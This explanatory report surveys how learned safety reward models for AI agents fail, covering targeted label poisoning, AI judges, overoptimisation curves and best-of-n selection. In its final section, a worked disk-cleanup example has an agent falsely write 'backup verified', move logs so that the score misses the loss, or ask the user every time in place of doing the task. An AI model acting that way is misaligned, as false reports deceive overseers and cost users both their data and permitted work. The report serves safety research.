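Errors concentrated in one kind of comparison can do far more harm than random errors. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons of chatbot replies, then looked for the comparisons that mattered most. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single recognisable theme. They kept 32 features that differed between preferred and rejected replies and that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. One of these features responded to content that promotes harm or discrimination.

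The researchers scored each comparison by how clearly these features separated the preferred reply from the rejected one. They then swapped the labels on the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions.

| Labels swapped | Swapped at random | Swapped on the clearest safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% |
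| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% |

About 500 wrong labels out of 102,000 lowered the model's safety accuracy by 9 points, while ten times as many random errors had no visible effect. Accuracy on ordinary chat didn't fall even with 5% of the labels swapped, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the problem. A larger model showed the same pattern, with safety accuracy dropping from 94.9% to 75.1% when 5% of the labels were swapped.

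This is close to a worst case, because Shi and colleagues chose the clearest examples of safe behaviour, which an honest expert is least likely to mislabel. But an attacker with access to the labels could do the same. Honest errors can cluster too, for example if a badly worded instruction leads every expert to treat `find` commands as harmless searches.

The technique can also help check labels. When the researchers removed the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores, safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2%. Removing more did not raise accuracy further, and they suggest that it also discarded rare but informative comparisons.

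### Comparisons or separate labels

Developers also have to decide whether to ask which of two plans is safer or whether each plan is safe. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on agents, with an AI judge in place of people. Their method, MOSAIC, trains an agent to make a plan, write out a safety check if it needs one, and then either use a tool or refuse the task. GPT-4o compares every pair of the agent's four attempts at a task, picking the safer and more appropriate one or declaring a tie. The reward for attempt i is the sum of its results against the other three:

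R(i) = Σ P(i, j)

Here P(i, j) is 1 if attempt i beats attempt j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so the reward lies between 0 and 3. The agent can earn up to 2 more points for correct formatting and loses some points for being long-winded.

In one example from training, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy, which is a harmless request.

| Attempt | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Reward |
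|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: refuses | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: gives a general answer | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3: lists common frequency ranges | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4: reads a research paper on the machine | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 |

The average reward is 1.5, so on these figures training reinforces attempts 4 and 1 and discourages the other two. The judge was instructed to prefer helping in borderline cases, but the refusal still came second.

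The judgements also contradict each other. Attempt 4 beat attempt 1, and attempt 1 beat attempt 2, yet attempt 2 tied with attempt 4. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this, because attempt 4 would need both a higher score than attempt 2 and the same score. Adding up the points still produces a ranking, but the ranking doesn't show the contradiction.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four models this way. The harm score and refusals in the table come from AgentHarm, which pairs malicious requests with similar harmless ones. The other columns come from Agent Security Bench, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output.

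| Model | Harm score | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks through requests | Successful attacks through tools | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
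| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

The same judge and reward affected the three models quite differently. Phi-4 became more helpful but less cautious and easier to attack. Qwen3-4B mainly got better at finishing harmless tasks, and Qwen3-30B resisted more attacks but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Each row describes a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings, its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, and it refused between 8% and 31% of harmless requests.

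To test whether comparisons were worthwhile, they trained the same model with a judge that instead labelled each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate. The harm score was 0.14, within the range of the six repeated runs with comparisons. Attacks through tools succeeded 44% of the time, against 33% with comparisons. The researchers stress this difference because 44% lies outside the 95% confidence interval for the average of the six runs, which is 26% to 40%. But they trained only one agent with labels, and single runs vary more than averages. Judging by the six runs, the attack success rate in another run with comparisons could have been anywhere from about 14% to 52%.

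The agent trained on labels did worse on every reported measure of harm and resistance to attack, so comparisons may well be better, but one run can't establish that. Removing the written safety check made a clearer difference. The agent then refused 59% of malicious requests, compared with a low of 75% in the six repeated runs.

The result also has little bearing on reward models fitted to labels. In MOSAIC, labels waste training data when all four attempts get the same one. But a reward model fitted to safe and unsafe labels normally outputs a continuous score, so it can still rank four attempts that all count as safe. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind for the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 106,000 prompts with replies, each labelled safe or unsafe based on written guidelines. The reward model scores the whole reply, including the reasoning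 before the answer.

Guo and colleagues treated safety as a yes-or-no question but helpfulness as a matter of degree. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model. The judge compared each pair of replies four times, with the replies in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They used both reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

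Han and colleagues at Meta made the opposite choice, training their safety reward model on experts' comparisons. Neither company reports trying both formats, so their choices don't show which works better. Meta's comparisons also came from prompts with harmful intent, so they would teach an agent little about accidental deletions.

Language models are more easily distracted when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave AI judges answers with features that the judges tended to favour but that didn't make the answers better. These features flipped the judges' preferences in about 35% of cases, but changed the verdict from absolute scores in only 9%. On a command line, such a feature could be a comment in a script claiming that the agent has verified a backup.

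AI judges may also pick winners between answers that differ little in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two groups of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When the model had to pick a winner, its choice changed on repeated comparisons for many closely matched answers.

Allowing ties, as MOSAIC does, should reduce this problem. But ties provide no preference to learn from, and their share in MOSAIC rose from about half at the start of training to three quarters by step 50. In one run, GPT-4o also preferred the attempt it saw first in about 60% of comparisons. Appearing first added about 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, as much as the split between the database experts. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias favours no attempt in the long run, but it adds noise to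 every reward.

However, Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which language models' comparisons matched human judgement better than their absolute scores did. Asking human experts for both a comparison and an absolute judgement of each plan, as in *Safe RLHF*, seems sensible, because labelling two plans takes little extra time once an expert has read them.

### AI judges in place of experts

An AI judge costs much less than a security expert, and several studies have found that its verdicts on agents' runs usually match people's. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two annotators with a background in agent safety each judged 216 runs and agreed on 210. The AI judge gave the same verdict on 202 of those 210, or 96%. For *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents on phone apps containing malicious content, an expert rechecked 76 runs that an automatic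 test could not settle and agreed with the AI judge on 70. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared an AI judge with doctoral students who specialise in safety. On two sets of 25 runs in which agents created and reused tools, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 and 0.82.

These figures are far higher than those for the alert analysts, but they measure something narrower. The annotators for *LPS-Bench* had specific safety criteria for each case, and the expert for *MobileWorldSafety* used the same definitions as the AI judge. The results show that a language model can apply a written standard about as well as a person, but a developer who hires security experts wants their judgement on cases that no written standard covers.

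These results also suggest that written criteria could make experts more consistent. The two annotators with criteria for each case agreed on 97% of runs, while the analysts who sorted alerts in their usual way agreed no more than chance would predict. But the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, and the psychiatrists disagreed despite their shared rubric. If criteria did settle most cases, an AI judge could apply them, and experts could better spend their time writing and revising them.

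Anthropic's classifier is the best evidence that an AI can judge commands. It caught 89% of the dangerous ones in the experiment with testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Anthropic has improved it largely by giving it more facts, such as which edits a command like `git reset --hard` would discard. After changes mostly of this kind, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, down from 12%.

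Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. However, a language model graded the harm, and people who approve commands by hand may differ in other ways from people who use the classifier.

The choice of AI judge could affect how cautious the agent becomes. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Kimi-K2 as MOSAIC's judge, the trained agent had a similar harm score (0.08, compared with 0.06 in a run with GPT-4o) but refused 24% of harmless requests, compared with 11% in the GPT-4o run. Both figures are within the range of the repeated GPT-4o runs, so the difference could be chance.

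If one AI judge is used for everything, its verdicts are also likely to share the same blind spots, which averaging can't remove. Among ten experts who have learned from different accidents, one may notice a risk that the others miss. Shared blind spots lead to the kind of concentrated mistake that did so much damage in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

### Testing experts and AI judges against real damage

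To find out whether experts are worth their cost, researchers would need to show the same pairs of command sequences to several experts and several AI judges, then compare their answers with the harm the commands cause. About 300 pairs would be enough to distinguish a judge that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70%.

The researchers could run each sequence on many copies of a server, some with backups and some without, and measure the average damage, because a reckless deletion often does no harm in a single run. The judges would see what the agent could have known when it acted, but not the damage. They would compare the two sequences in each pair and label each one as safe or unsafe. Some experts would answer again months later, as in the CVSS study, and the AI judges would see every pair in both orders.

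If the AI judges predicted the damage as well as the experts did, developers could reserve the experts for writing criteria and checking samples. If individual experts often disagreed but their majority was usually right, that would favour paying five experts to judge each pair over collecting five times as many pairs. The worst result for a reward model would be experts who agreed with each other but were wrong, because the model would learn their mistake and still predict their held-out comparisons accurately.

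Some harms, such as those from a database left open to the internet, would appear in such a test only if the researchers also attacked the servers.

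## How much optimisation a learned score can bear

A safety score can agree with experts on nearly every pair of plans and still mislead an agent that is optimised heavily against it, because more optimisation gives the score's errors more influence. Researchers have measured this effect in chatbots since 2020, and a study from September 2026 relates the useful amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons used to train the score.

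### How selection favours errors

Suppose an agent proposes ten command sequences for freeing disk space, and a safety reward model scores them. Each score is the sequence's true safety plus an error. Suppose also that both average zero.

| Sequence | True safety | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
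| 6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 7 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 10 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Sequence 3 has the highest score, at 1.9, but its true safety is only 0.6. That is better than average but well below sequence 1, which the model scored too low. Sequence 3 also has the largest error in the table, as one should expect, because an error that raises a sequence's score helps it reach the top.

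*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average, because choosing the highest estimate creates a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

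How much of a high score is real depends on how widely true safety and the errors vary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where both follow bell curves. With averages of zero, it is

expected true reward = score × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any score is real. With variances of 1, the best of ten scores averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is true safety and 1.09 is error. A perfect score would have found a sequence with an average true safety of 1.54.

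Under this formula, choosing from more candidates always raises average true safety, which reaches 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100. For true safety to fall, the score has to be badly wrong about some unusual candidates. Suppose one sequence in a hundred uses a command that no expert judged, and any such sequence has a true safety of −3 but a score of 8. It is then chosen whenever it appears among the candidates.

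| Sequences to choose from | Chance that one is the overrated kind | Average true safety of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.25 |

Choosing from about ten candidates works best here. With 100, the average choice is much worse than a random one, although its score is far higher. Gao and colleagues think the true reward fell in their experiments mainly because of errors on unusual outputs.

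### The peak in chatbot experiments

Measuring the true reward during training would mean asking people to judge thousands of new replies at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

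The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, whose proxy score was nearly four times the sponge's but whose gold score was −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The rise and fall in gold score is therefore an average pattern that single prompts may not follow.

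Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method. They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gain in gold score is

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. Each method has its own values. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives these results:

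| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a distance of 2, with a gain of 1. The KL divergence at that point is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. At twice the peak distance, the chatbot is no better than it was at the start. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

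The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right near the start.

Larger proxies could bear more optimisation. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. The size of the chatbot mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, which is limited evidence about stronger agents, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the score.

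The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β followed no simple formula. Reusing the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the average penalty from 0.693, the level for pure guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

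If an expert needs five minutes per pair, 2,000 comparisons take about 167 hours. Fewer comparisons may be enough now, because these proxies were GPT-3 models, and the driving game and simulated robots described earlier needed only 500 to 900.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a divergence that is safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with the other. Penalising KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early.

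The same rise and fall appears when people judge the results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and optimised them to different degrees against a learned reward. People preferred the summaries from lightly optimised models to those from the starting model. With more optimisation, the summaries got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

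Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods that, like SafeMobile, adjust a model's probabilities directly. The models had up to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4's verdicts served as the true reward. Performance again rose and then fell, and the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Models allowed to move far from the starting policy often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

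### The limit set by the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias give a formula that includes the amount of data, which the earlier work lacked. They start with a simplified model that has a very long list of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. People have compared M pairs of responses, which they chose without knowing the rewards or the prompt.

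The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. Its average gain then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

For an agent, p could be the share of judged command sequences that would be sensible ways to do a new task. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) determines the limit.

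The argument for K uses a standard inequality from information theory. If a policy moves a KL divergence of K away from its starting point, the new average of any quantity f is at most K + log E₀[e^f], where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. Let f be t times the reward above average, for some positive number t. The starting policy picks responses without regard to reward, so the bell curve gives E₀[e^f] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

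t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the value that makes the limit tightest, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The limit for M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best guess for any other response is still the average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant response that was part of a comparison. On average, there are at most 2pM of these. The highest of m draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to the limit σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 allows for falling back on an average response. This limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, even if the experts never make a mistake.

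With expert data, M is likely to be small. The table uses p = 0.01. Its third column gives the KL divergence at which the two limits are equal, and the last column gives the equivalent for best-of-n selection.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL budget K | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 | Best of about 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 | Best of about 545 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | Best of about 5,400 |

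Collecting 100,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 would take 100 times as much expert time but raise the largest possible gain by only 1.4σ.

The limit depends on p and M only through their product, so raising p may be cheaper than paying experts for more comparisons. If p, the share of judged sequences relevant to the agent's next task, rises from one in a hundred to one in ten, 1,000 comparisons give the same limit as 10,000 did before. A company whose agents mostly maintain databases should therefore have its experts compare database work.

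The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Roughly speaking, a budget of K lets a policy pick out the best one in e^K responses. The comparisons can identify the best of at most about 2pM, and picking out rarer responses gains nothing, so e^K should be roughly proportional to pM. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify adding about 2.3 to K, not multiplying it by ten, which would let the policy move much further than the comparisons can support.

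The formula gives a ceiling on the gain, but it doesn't predict that the true reward will fall. Part of the proof assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that nobody compared gets the average score. More optimisation against such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured therefore come from neural networks that give high scores to some responses even though the comparisons provide little evidence about them.

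Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. When the data and the KL budget are both large, the gain approaches

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))})

The ceiling is at most about √2 times as high. But the guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, where M is the number of comparisons. That takes 800 comparisons when p = 0.1, but 80,000 when p = 0.01, which is more than any team of security experts is likely to make.

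To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Another model wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts about coding, mathematics and other subjects, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

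Theory predicts that this peak should grow with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A log M curve explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all the alternatives.

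This is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly as comparisons accumulate, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because every curve had two free coefficients and the fits therefore don't test the √2 or the value of p. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice about setting K rests mainly on theory. The researchers located each peak with the gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have. They simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing replies, and left tests with human judgements and real training to future work.

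### From chat replies to commands

The model's assumptions fit command sequences poorly, and some of the errors make the ceiling too low. Two sequences that delete files in the same way will be about equally risky, so a judgement of one is evidence about the other. The model assumes that rewards are independent and that a comparison gives no information about other responses. If a reward model learned to recognise unchecked deletions in general from a few dozen comparisons, the real gain could exceed the ceiling.

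Other differences make the ceiling less useful. Safety on a real server probably doesn't follow a bell curve, because most sequences may be about equally safe while a few destroy everything. Even the gold scores for chat replies had longer tails on the bad side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The formula limits how far the policy can rise above average but not how far it can fall, and the fall matters more when the main aim is to avoid one disaster in a thousand runs.

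Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model to study the losses. Under their conditions, people must supply a prohibitively large number of bits of information before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise a reward based on outcomes, whether the designers write the reward by hand or fit it to choices. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons provide at most 10,000 bits. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The argument applies less directly to a score based on the commands themselves, and present agents are far from perfect maximisers.

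An agent also changes the system it works on, so the effect of each command depends on the commands before it. The closest evidence comes from simulated robots. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) starts with a policy that copies demonstrations. At every step, a planner generates 256 variations of the policy's next 20 moves and scores them with a reward model fitted to comparisons. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out only the first move of the result. The developer can make the planner optimise the score harder by concentrating the weight on the top-scoring variations.

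In one experiment, a researcher compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer and could not choose a winner in 55 of them. The other answers agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward model predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy. The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but when a search optimised hard against the learned score, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

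The pairs the person could not separate seem to have been important. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by the true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and the result was the same when they left out 55 random pairs. When they used only the pairs the person had found easy, also ranked by the true reward, the drawer never opened. A developer who discards close comparisons to get cleaner labels, as some agent studies do, may therefore be removing the information most useful for optimisation.

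Other cases also show that a reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still score a planner's options poorly. One model fitted to 500 computer-generated comparisons was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward on the plans the planner was choosing between.

Within each task, the true reward roughly followed the same kind of curve as best-of-n selection in chatbots, d × (α − β × d). With 500 comparisons, α was negative for the drawer task and for a task in which the arm slides a plate, so even gentle search lowered the true reward. For the drawer, α grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and became positive at about 1,200, but 2,000 were not enough to make it positive for the plate. In a task with a window, search helped with any number of comparisons, so the number needed can differ greatly between tasks that seem similarly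 difficult.

### Choosing the safest of several plans

Developers can overoptimise a learned score even without training the agent against it, if they run the safest-scoring of n command sequences that the agent proposes. This is best-of-n selection, one of the two methods with which Gao and colleagues produced overoptimisation. With selection, the system's KL divergence from the agent alone is about 0.6 when n is 4, 1.8 when n is 16 and 3.2 when n is 64.

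Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the true reward can get worse once n passes a threshold, which depends on the score's error and on how often the model proposes good answers. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. They also show that some loss is unavoidable. Whatever selection method a developer uses, there are cases in which the result falls short of the best answer by at least

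¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the score's average squared error, and C measures how rarely the model proposes the best answer. If an agent finds the safest plan in one attempt out of 100, C is 100. If ε is also 0.1, the loss can be at least 0.25, which is 2.5 times the typical error in the score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that the problem remains when researchers measure how often a chosen answer beats the model's usual ones.

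*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a more optimistic theorem, that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. If so, a developer could raise n until measured safety starts to fall, and then stop. But the theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose plans are good (worth 1) if their score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad (worth 0) otherwise. The average worth of the chosen plan is 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.07 for n = 30 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem is safe to use when plans get steadily better and then steadily worse as their scores rise, which a developer would need to check.

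The worst case grows quickly with the number of plans, n. Bakshi and Bose show that if the errors of n plans have standard deviation s, the error of the chosen plan can exceed the average by up to s × √(n − 1). This is 3s for ten plans and about 10s for 100. It happens when the score is badly wrong about one plan and right about the rest, as it might be if one plan included a rare destructive command that was absent from the reward model's training data.

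They also tested best-of-n selection on the robot arm. The candidates were noisy versions of the copied policy's action, and a perfect score would have recovered the original action. With a reward model fitted to 500 comparisons, taking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates instead of a random one lowered the true reward from 755 to 530 for the drawer and from 878 to 375 for the plate. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a random candidate for every n they tried. These comparisons were computer-generated, and experts' mistakes could raise the number needed.

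The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences of its steps. Choosing the better-scoring of two commands adds only about 0.19, but after 16 steps an agent that does this every time has passed 3.0, the entire budget for 1,000 comparisons in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes a single choice per prompt, but it suggests that small choices repeated over a long run could use up the budget that a small set of expert judgements allows.

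A system that blocks low-scoring commands can have the same problem if it lets the agent keep trying. If a share q of the agent's commands passes the check, retrying until one passes produces commands with a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the agent's original distribution. This is about 0.1 if 90% pass and 4.6 if only 1% do. An agent that reads the reason for each rejection and adapts could move further from that distribution. If the system instead hands the task to a person after the first rejection, it never uses the score to choose among the agent's alternatives.

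To find out how large n can safely be, a developer would have to measure real harm at several values of n. For chat replies, people can rate a few hundred new samples. But if choosing from more plans raised an agent's rate of serious accidents from 1 in 1,000 runs to 3 in 1,000, detecting the increase reliably would take about 8,000 runs at each setting. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, argue for searching through an agent's possible runs, including unlikely ones, instead of sampling a few. Their method found unsafe runs that ordinary tests missed. It still needs a judge to recognise unsafe runs, and the learned safety score would be a poor choice because it would approve the unsafe runs that it overrates.

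## What agents learn in place of caution

Training an agent on a learned safety score rewards every run that the score overrates, however the agent got the high score. Experiments with flawed rewards have produced models that refuse safe tasks, make a show of being careful, invent evidence for their choices, or cause harm that nobody measures.

The disk-space example can illustrate all four failures, with invented numbers. As before, the agent earns 1 point for every 10 GB it frees, and the safety score has a weight of 6. Suppose the experts accept deleting all the logs if the agent has first checked that a backup holds them. In the runs they compared, every agent that reported such a check had made it. The reward model may then learn to drop its penalty for deletion whenever the agent writes "backup verified". Suppose the model also detects deleted files but not moved ones.

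| What the agent does | Task reward | Safety score | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes all logs | 7 | −1 | 1 | Logs lost |
| Deletes only expired logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | Task done safely |
| Asks the user, every time | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | Disk stays full |
| Writes "backup verified" without checking, deletes all logs | 7 | 0 | 7 | Logs lost |
| Moves all logs to temporary storage that empties on restart | 7 | 0 | 7 | Logs lost at the next restart |

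Until the agent discovers one of the last two options, it does best by asking about every disk and freeing no space. After that, it does best by destroying the logs. As before, no weight makes careful deletion the best choice, and above 14 the agent goes back to asking every time.

### How the wrong features get into the score

The false backup message works because of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies good choices in its data but isn't the reason for them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used a known true reward to label 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained a robot on the model's score.

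| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all of the data for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict the comparisons from the spoon's position along a line, without learning that the best position was at the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. The learned reward gave the spinning arm an average of 45.0 and a properly trained arm 3.4, so the error was in the reward rather than the optimisation.

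Removing irrelevant measurements, such as the speed of each joint, made the reaching robot perform much better. This is harder to do with command sequences, because a full trajectory contains thousands of incidental details and nobody can list in advance which ones matter.

These reward models did well on new comparisons because the comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on such data and its accuracy on the optimised policy's output. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each run's relative probability by e^(reward/β), so a small error in the reward can become a very large error in that probability. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula to describe the change in the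 data.

Suppose an agent falsely reports a backup check in one run out of a thousand, such runs earn 1 point more than the rest, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a false report by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 22 to 1, so about 96% of runs now contain a false report. If the reward model scores only these runs incorrectly, its error rate rises from 0.1% before training to 96% afterwards, although none of its scores have changed.

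An accurate reward model can also fail to improve the agent much if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit is proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. A less accurate reward model can therefore train the agent faster if it separates the agent's likely attempts more clearly. An agent trained on scores that are too close together doesn't learn a bad habit, but it stays about as careless as it was.

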